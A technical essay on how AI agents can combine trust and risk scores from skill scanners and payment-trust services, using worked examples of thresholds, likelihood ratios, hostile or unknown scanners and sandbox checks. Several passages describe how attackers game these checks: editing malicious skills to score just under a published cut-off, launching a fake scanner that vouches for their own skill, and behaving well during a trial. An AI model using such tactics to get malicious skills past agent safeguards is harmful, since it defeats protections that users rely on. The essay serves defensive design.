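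*POLAR* (2026) shows similar bunching in a system that screens agents' plans, partly by whether their steps can be reversed or compensated for. The system admits plans that score at least 0.80. All 979 admitted plans had one of four scores, and 105 scored 0.810. Raising the cut-off to 0.81 would have kept those 105 plans, but raising it to 0.82 would have removed them all. This bunching came from coarse categories and isn't evidence of manipulation.

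A published cut-off invites manipulation, because an attacker can edit a skill until it passes. Suppose a marketplace blocks scores of 50 or more, and 300 good skills and six malicious ones score between 45 and 49. The risk in that band is 2.0%. If attackers then edit 60 more malicious skills to score 49, the risk rises to 18%, almost four times the agent's risk cut-off. Trust scores have the same problem when agents buy just enough ratings to reach a minimum. An agent with recent outcomes can detect this by separately checking the risk among scores that only just pass.

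### Blocking on any flag or only on every flag

Agents can also combine scanners by counting flags. A cautious agent might block a skill if any scanner flags it. If ten independent scanners each wrongly flag 5% of good skills, the chance that none of them flags a given good skill is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The agent would therefore block about 40% of good skills.

An agent that blocks only if every scanner agrees has the opposite problem. If each scanner independently catches 80% of malicious skills, all ten catch a given one only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. An attacker needs to evade only one scanner. The table gives the expected loss for the example's costs and 2% base rate.

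| Rule | Good skills blocked | Malicious skills allowed | Average loss per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never block | 0% | 100% | 0.400 |
| Use one scanner | 5% | 20% | 0.129 |
| Block if any of ten flags | 40% | Almost 0% | 0.393 |
| Block only if all ten flag | Almost 0% | 89% | 0.357 |
| Block if at least four flag | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.001 |

Both extreme rules are much worse than using a single scanner. The likelihood ratios determine the best number of flags to require. A flag has a ratio of 80/5, or 16, and a pass has a ratio of 20/95, or 0.21. Three flags and seven passes give a combined ratio of 0.08, which is below the required 2.45. Four flags and six passes give 5.7, so the best rule requires at least four flags.

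Real scanners aren't this independent. If all ten copied one another, any rule for combining them would give the same result as one scanner. But in practice, a rule that requires a flag from any one scanner can still give very different results from a rule that requires flags from all of them. On ClawHub, 53% of skills had a flag from at least one of the three scanners that Koc and colleagues compared, and 0.7% had flags from all three.

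A single flag can be enough if it is strong evidence by itself, such as an exact match with known malware. It can also be enough if each scanner looks for a different kind of attack, because the other scanners' passes are then weak evidence against the attack it found. False alarms still add up, however, as in one filter that Kumar and Sahaym tested, which removes a document if any of three tests finds it unusual. Its designers set false alarm limits for the separate tests that add up to 10%, and the measured rate was 9.8%.

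False alarms still do harm when a person reviews every flagged item. With the ten scanners above, people would have to review about 3,900 good skills to find 200 malicious ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less reliable as alerts accumulate, so the best cut-off depends on how many alerts they have already handled. Lowering the cut-off could then let more attacks through, because tired reviewers approve some of the malicious skills that the scanners flagged.

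### Fixed minimums in payment software

Software that checks an agent's trust score before accepting or sending a payment often requires a fixed minimum score. The example minimums in its documentation vary widely.

- MolTrust's *Protocol-Agnostic Trust Middleware* (2026) requires a score of 60 out of 100 for payments and 0 for read-only services.
- AgentScore uses a minimum of 50 out of 100.
- *x402 agent score* uses 25 out of 100 and lets agents without a score through.
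- *trust gate* accepts an agent with a score of 5.4 because it exceeds a minimum of 4, apparently out of 10.

An agent rated 5.4 out of 10 would score 54 after rescaling and pass all of these minimums except MolTrust's. Without rescaling, it would fail all four. These numbers are configuration examples, and a user who copies one also adopts whatever balance of errors it implies. MolTrust doesn't state how many agents with a score of 60 go on to cause harm. Its minimum for payments doesn't vary with the amount, and by default the software lets agents through if the scoring service is unreachable.

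Some products add other conditions. AgentRadar's *x402 trust* can block payment to a seller with a low score or a "BLOCKED" verdict. HKU SPACE's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a mandatory check before every payment. A low score or a scam flag can cause a seller to fail this check. Each added condition can catch more fraud but also adds false alarms.

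AgentLair (2026) offers a price scale as an alternative. Trusted agents pay the normal price, unknown agents pay ten times as much, and the service blocks flagged agents. If a request normally costs one cent, an unknown agent pays nine cents extra. The surcharge covers the added risk only if unknown agents cause, on average, less than nine cents of additional damage per request.

Quadri's framework lets users tighten the rules but never loosen them. A company can lower the "critical" risk threshold from 85 to 75, for example, but can't raise it to 95. This limits the harm from a careless user or a forged recommendation, since either can only cause too much blocking. But the design assumes that the default is never too strict. Suppose a platform blocks skills at a 4.8% risk, based on a loss of 1 for blocking a safe skill and 20 for allowing a malicious one. One user tests skills on a disposable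 machine, where a malicious skill causes a loss of only 2. For a skill with a 14% risk, that user's expected loss is 0.86 from blocking it and 0.28 from allowing it, but the user can't raise the cut-off to allow it.

### When one threshold is sound

A global threshold is easy to understand, and an auditor can check whether the agent followed it. It also makes it hard for a seller to sway the agent with persuasive text. The payment check that HKU SPACE describes runs as fixed code for every payment, so a language model doesn't decide whether to apply it.

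Sometimes the exact cut-off hardly matters. Kumar and Sahaym built a rule based on the costs of errors and found that it changed no decisions in 12 of 26 test conditions. If nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, most cut-offs between them give the same result.

One cut-off is sound if the agent applies it to calibrated probabilities for one population and every decision has the same costs. In the running example, the agent can use 4.8% for every skill it considers installing, whichever producers scored it, because recalibration has already corrected for the differences between their scales. When the costs or the base rate change, *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains how to adjust the cut-off without building a new model.

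An agent that always faces the same decision doesn't need a full map from scores to probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the probability only has to be accurate at the cut-off, because the order of the scores is enough above and below it. The agent can also use the method in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) and choose, for each producer, the raw cut-off that would have given the lowest loss on past items. In the example's record, never blocking gives an average loss of 0.400. Blocking on A's 0.80 or on B's 35 gives a lower loss, but blocking on C's 7.2 gives 0.516, so the agent would learn to ignore C's score.

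*CORA* (2026) sets the cut-off for an agent that operates a phone by limiting harm instead of minimising expected loss. It caps the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and that the agent carries out. By that measure, blocking on A's 0.80 alone would let through 120 malicious skills out of 10,000, or 1.2%, which would meet a limit of 1.5% but not one of 1%. Such a limit is easy to audit, but it doesn't count the good skills that the agent blocks to meet it.

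Quadri claims only that users can inspect and adjust the framework's default settings, not that those settings are optimal. A cut-off based on costs can be just as easy to inspect and adjust if the agent records the two costs, the base rate and the likelihood ratio of each score. A user who disagrees with the block on skill 2 could then challenge a specific figure, such as the cost of 20, and see that lowering it to 16 would reverse the decision.

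## Deciding when the scorer is unknown

Every likelihood ratio in the running example came from a record of outcomes, which an agent doesn't have for a new producer. Suppose nobody the agent trusts has ever used producer D, and D gives skill 3 a risk score of 0.90 out of 1. No other producer has scored the skill, so the agent's estimate before D's report was the base rate of 2%.

### Three ways to read a stranger's score

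The agent could ignore the score, which amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability stays at 2%, and the agent installs the skill. GoDaddy's *Trust Index Open Specification* similarly forbids scoring services from accepting attestations from verifiers they haven't validated. Ignoring unknown scorers protects the agent from manipulation, but it can increase the agent's losses. If D catches 80% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, acting on its flags would cut the average loss per skill from 0.400 to 0.129.

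If the agent instead took the score at face value, it would raise its risk estimate from 2% to 90%, which requires a likelihood ratio of 441. A producer that catches 80% of malicious skills would have to flag fewer than one good skill in 500 to reach that ratio, and the flags of Chen and colleagues' scanner had a ratio of about 13. Taking scores at face value is also cautious only when they are high. If D gave skill 1 a score of 0.01, the agent would cut its estimate from 32.9% to 1% and install the skill because of a score from an unknown producer.

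A better approach is to start from what new producers of D's kind are usually like. Suppose half of them are useful, with the 80% and 5% rates above, and the other half are uninformative and flag 20% of all skills, malicious or not. The agent doesn't know what D's finer gradations mean, so it treats 0.90 simply as a flag:

- Chance of a flag on a malicious skill: ½ × 80% + ½ × 20% = 50%
- Chance of a flag on a good skill: ½ × 5% + ½ × 20% = 12.5%

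The ratio is 50/12.5, or 4, which raises the risk from 2% to 7.5%. That is above the 4.8% cut-off, so the agent would block the skill. If D had passed the skill, the ratio would be 50/87.5, or 0.57, and the risk would fall to 1.2%.

The agent has to average the rates, not the ratios. A flag from a useful producer has a ratio of 16 and a flag from an uninformative one has a ratio of 1, but the mean of these ratios, 8.5, is too high because uninformative producers raise most of the false alarms.

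The prior can come from data on existing scanners. If D is equally likely to resemble any of the three scanners in Xiong and Zhang's audit, its flag has a ratio of 2.8, barely above the 2.45 needed for a block. But those scanners were established products, and the audit's standard covered more than malice, so 2.8 may be too high for a new scanner's flag.

A producer might also publish its own likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer (2022) argue in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* that people who receive a ratio from a forensic expert shouldn't simply multiply it into their own odds. They should ask how likely the expert was to report that ratio if each proposition were true. Suppose D claims a ratio of 1,000 for skill 3, and the agent is 95% sure that the claim is sound. A sound producer makes that claim for 50% of malicious skills and 0.05% of good ones, and an unsound one makes it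 for 10% of both. With that 5% doubt, the agent's own ratio is 88, less than a tenth of the ratio D claimed.

### Judging a producer by what it reports

A flag also changes the agent's opinion of D. At a 2% base rate, a useful producer flags 6.5% of skills and an uninformative one flags 20%, so one flag lowers the chance that D is useful from 50% to 25%. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes two Bayesian models in which a source becomes less credible when it claims something implausible, such as that the Earth is flat.

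An agent that relies on this effect risks distrusting a producer for being right about something unexpected. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated groups of 30 to 90 agents who had to decide whether a claim was true. Some agents revised their trust in a source according to how well its reports fitted their current beliefs. Others assumed throughout that every source was right 66% of the time. The two strategies were about equally accurate, but when agents revised their trust, some groups split into members who were almost certain of opposite answers, even without communicating. Groups with fixed trust split only when their members communicated.

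This somewhat supports choosing a moderate ratio and keeping it until outcomes arrive. A source that is right 66% of the time has a ratio of 1.9, which would raise skill 3 to only 3.8%. But the simulated agents started at 50%, and the evidence they received from the world was always better than chance, so the result may not apply to rare attacks or dishonest producers.

D's overall flag rate is safer evidence than any single surprising report. Out of 1,000 random skills, a useful producer should flag about 65 and an uninformative one about 200. This comparison depends on the base rate, so the start of a malware campaign could make a useful producer look uninformative.

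### Hostile producers

The prior so far assumes that D is at worst uninformative. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* makes a similar assumption when it defines a partly reliable source as more reliable than a randomizer but less reliable than a truth-teller. But in an open market, an attacker can launch a scanner. Suppose a hostile producer passes every malicious skill and flags 20% of good ones to hurt competitors. The table splits the probability that D is not hostile equally between useful and uninformative producers.

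| Chance that D is hostile | Ratio of a flag | Risk after a flag | Ratio of a pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 7.5% | 0.57 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 2.9 | 5.5% | 0.70 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0% | 0.90 | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0.54 | 1.1% | 1.10 | 2.2% |

Once the chance that D is hostile passes 28%, a flag from D no longer justifies a block. In the last row, a flag lowers the estimated risk and a pass raises it.

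The agent also has reasons to treat a stranger's flag and pass differently. The loss from wrongly believing a pass is 20, compared with 1 for a flag. If the agent assumes a 20% chance that D is hostile, a pass from D would lower skill 2's estimated risk from 5.8% to 4.1%, and the agent would install it. An attacker could get that result by launching a scanner and having it pass the attacker's own skill.

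Attackers also choose which reports to send. Suppose 30% of malicious skills arrive with a clean report from an unknown scanner, but only 5% of good ones do. The clean report has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the risk that the skill is malicious from 2% to 10.9%. This applies to reports that come with the skill, not to those from a scanner the agent picked.

A flag is also easier to check than a pass, because D can point to the command it considers dangerous and the agent can look at it. A pass means D found nothing dangerous, which the agent can't confirm without inspecting the whole skill.

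I think a sensible default is to give an unknown producer's pass a ratio of 1 and to give its flag some weight, preferably by prompting a check. The agent should count all unknown producers together as one, because a single attacker can create many of them. Competitors can still abuse this rule by raising false alarms. The *Trust Index Open Specification* limits a similar danger by forbidding services to block someone automatically because of a report of past misconduct. It cites the history of spam block lists, whose operators could cut off whole ranges of internet addresses while legitimate senders had no recourse.

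Honest producers can also be one-sided. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, a paper on political sources, separates the direction and strength of a source's bias from its expertise. Suppose a firm that sells protection flags 90% of malicious skills and 45% of good ones. Its flag is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2, but its pass is strong evidence, with a ratio of 0.18. A marketplace that is reluctant to flag its own listings might flag 20% of malicious skills and 1% of good ones. Its flag is then strong evidence, with a ratio of 20, and its pass is weak evidence, with a ratio of 0.81.

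### Acting on an uncertain probability

Often the agent is unsure of the probability itself. For an unscored skill on ClawHub, the base rate might be 0.16%, as in the survey, or 20%, as during the malware campaign.

If the agent minimises expected loss, only the average probability matters for a single decision, because the expected loss from each action is linear in the probability. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a campaign is under way, the average is 2.1%, and it allows the skill. It should block the skill once the chance of a campaign exceeds 23%. The rule's weakness is that someone has to estimate the chance of a campaign.

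A worst-case rule needs only the range. If the agent allows the skill, the expected loss could be as high as 20 × 20%, or 4. If it blocks the skill, the expected loss could be at most 99.84% × 1, or about 1, so it blocks. But an agent that knows nothing and uses a range from 0% to 100% blocks everything, so anyone who can make the agent less certain can stop it from working.

Another rule limits regret, meaning the extra expected loss compared with the action that would have been best. If the probability lies between L and H, with the cut-off in between:

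- Largest regret from allowing: 20H − (1 − H) = 21H − 1
- Largest regret from blocking: (1 − L) − 20L = 1 − 21L

Allowing has the smaller maximum regret when the middle of the range, (L + H)/2, is below the usual cut-off of 1/21, or about 4.8%. For a range from 0.5% to 6%, the middle is 3.25%, so the agent allows the skill. The worst-case rule would block it, because the largest loss is 1.2 from allowing and 0.995 from blocking. I would use expected loss where the agent has any basis for a prior, and keep the worst-case rule for harms that it can't undo.

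Some calibration methods return a range instead of a single probability. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that the formal guarantee often applies to the whole range and may not hold if someone reduces it to one number. A producer that uses such a method should therefore publish the range.

### When a further check is worth its price

The agent can also postpone the decision and run the skill in a sandbox or ask a person. The value of a check is the reduction in expected loss that it brings:

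value of a check = lowest expected loss now − average of the lowest expected losses after each possible result

A check that always reveals the truth removes the whole expected loss, so its value is the smaller of 20p and 1 − p. If running it adds a loss of c, it is worth running when p is between c/20 and 1 − c. Its value is highest, about 0.95, at the cut-off.

A sandbox is less reliable. Suppose it catches 80% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. For skill 2, blocking without a check has an expected loss of 0.94. With the sandbox, the agent installs the skill if it passes and blocks it otherwise:

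- Malicious and missed: 5.8% × 20% × 20 = 0.23
- Good but flagged: 94.2% × 2% × 1 = 0.02

The total is 0.25, so the sandbox run is worth up to 0.69. The table lists a loss of 0.1 for a sandbox run and 0.5 for a reviewer who is always right. For D, the chance of hostility is 20%.

| Skill | Risk | Value of a perfect check | Value of the sandbox | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 2.0% | 0.40 | 0.30 | Sandbox |
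| Skill 3, flagged by D | 5.5% | 0.94 | 0.71 | Sandbox |
| Skill 2 | 5.8% | 0.94 | 0.69 | Sandbox |
| Skill 1 | 32.9% | 0.67 | 0 | Person |

Running the sandbox on skill 1 would not help, because even after a pass the risk would be 9.1% and the agent would still block it. For skill 3, D's flag alone would lead to a block, but it is better to run a quick check first than to act on the flag alone.

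The same reasoning gives a value for learning about D. Suppose D is equally likely to be useful or uninformative, and the agent has no sandbox for ordinary decisions. Acting on D's flags gives an average loss of 0.323 per skill. If the agent knew which kind D was, it would follow a useful D and ignore an uninformative one, for an average loss of (0.129 + 0.400)/2, or 0.265. Knowing would therefore reduce the loss by 0.058 per skill, or 58 over 1,000 skills, so a trial is worth a fair amount of effort if the agent expects to use D often.

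### What a producer could publish

D could spare its consumers much of this guesswork. Lund and Iyer conclude that experts should publish data on how their methods perform, since a recipient who doesn't know what an expert tends to report has little reason to be moved by even the strongest opinion. For a skill scanner, a usable report might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Use to the consumer |
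|---|---|---|
| Event | The skill sends user data to an undisclosed address | Shows whether two scores concern the same harm |
| Population | Public ClawHub listings, 2% of them bad | Allows a correction for another base rate |
| Time horizon | Within 90 days of installation | Shows when an outcome counts as final |
| Method version | 3.2 | Keeps old and new scores apart |
| Outcome history | Scores of 0.80 or more went to 120 of 200 bad skills and 490 of 9,800 good ones | Gives a ratio of 12 and shows how much data supports it |
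| "Cannot conclude" | Returned when files are encrypted or missing | Separates a lack of evidence from a middling risk |

A producer can invent its history, so the agent should check that field. *AGTP-TRUST* requires scores to be signed and dated, which makes the history easier to check.

Existing designs treat missing evidence differently. The *Trust Index Open Specification* lowers a dimension's score when data for it are missing. In its example, a payment agent refuses to wire $50,000 because the recipient scores 12 out of 100 for solvency. The recipient could be short of money or could just lack recent proof of its funds. The scores come with a list of named risk factors, such as a stale solvency proof, which partly resolves the ambiguity. The index builds on the identity system described in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026). That paper lists optional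 documents that raise particular scores, so an honest newcomer can score low just for registering with the minimum. HOL instead leaves missing components out of its average.

In the draft *Composite Trust Query Response Format for Agentic-Payment Audit Chains* (Hopley, 2026), a verifier examines the linked receipts behind a payment made with the x402 protocol and returns one of four answers, including one specifically for missing evidence.

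| Answer | Typical reason | What the consumer does |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTED | All receipts are valid and consistent | Proceed |
| PROVISIONAL | A payment isn't final yet | Proceed with caution |
| INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE | Receipts are missing | Wait for more data |
| UNTRUSTED | Someone reversed the payment | Stop |

With only three answers, a verifier would have to give the same answer for "we checked, and the answer is no" and "we couldn't tell", although more data could resolve only the second. Hopley also forbids verifiers to replace the answer with a score. This rule makes the answers easy to act on, but they don't show how often a TRUSTED payment goes wrong, and each verifier applies its own standard. The format also doesn't establish that the verifier is honest. Hopley recommends confirming that the receipts exist when dealing with a new verifier, rechecking a sample of answers, and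 asking again when an answer is old. Consumers must also confirm that the verifier answered the question they asked.

"Cannot conclude" can be evidence. If a scanner returns it for 20% of malicious skills and 5% of good ones, because attackers hide their code more often, the result has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of malice. An agent that treated it as no evidence would give attackers a reason to encrypt their files.

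### From an incoming score to a logged outcome

The following procedure puts these pieces in order. The last column shows what supports each step.

| Step | What the agent does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store the score with its producer, version, date, direction and the exact files scored | Argument, plus cases where an update moved scores across a cut-off |
| 2 | If the producer has a record for this event and population, look up the score's ratio and shrink it if the record is short | Evidence from forecasting and machine learning, not from skill scanners |
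| 3 | If it has no record, use a prior ratio for a flag and 1 for a pass, and count all unknown producers as one | Argument |
| 4 | Give "cannot conclude" its own ratio | Argument |
| 5 | Group or discount producers that share data or models | Evidence that errors are correlated; the size of the discount is a judgment |
| 6 | Multiply the base-rate odds by the remaining ratios | Proof, if the ratios are right and the remaining evidence is independent |
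| 7 | Compare the expected losses of allowing, blocking and each available check, including its price, and choose the lowest | Proof, if the costs and probabilities are right |
| 8 | Log the probability, the reports and the action before the outcome is known | Argument |
| 9 | Record outcomes, and run a random sample of blocked skills in a sandbox | Evidence that records without blocked items mislead; the sample size is a judgment |
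| 10 | Update every producer's record, including those whose scores had no effect | Evidence that some forecasters are consistently better than others |

D gains weight through steps 9 and 10, and the agent can speed this up with a test. Suppose the agent sends D 20 known malicious skills and 40 known good ones, none of them on public malware lists that D could have copied. D flags 16 of the malicious skills and 3 of the good ones, so its flag rate is 10.7 times higher for malicious skills. With the shrinkage strength of 20 used earlier, testing 20 malicious skills puts D's new ratio halfway, on a log scale, between 10.7 and the starting ratio of 2.9. The new ratio is 5.5, so a flag from D now raises a 2% risk to 10.1%.

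D's passes need a stricter limit, since a hostile producer can behave well during a trial and then vouch for one malicious skill. Agent402's *Check an x402 seller's trust evidence* describes a comparable limit for sellers. Its software tries unproven sellers only after all proven ones, caps the price of each call and marks the seller as unproven on the receipt. The agent could let D's passes count only for actions that could do little harm, such as reading a public file, and allow riskier actions as D's record grows. The agent should keep mixing known malicious skills into its requests after the trial, so that D can't tell which answers the agent will check.
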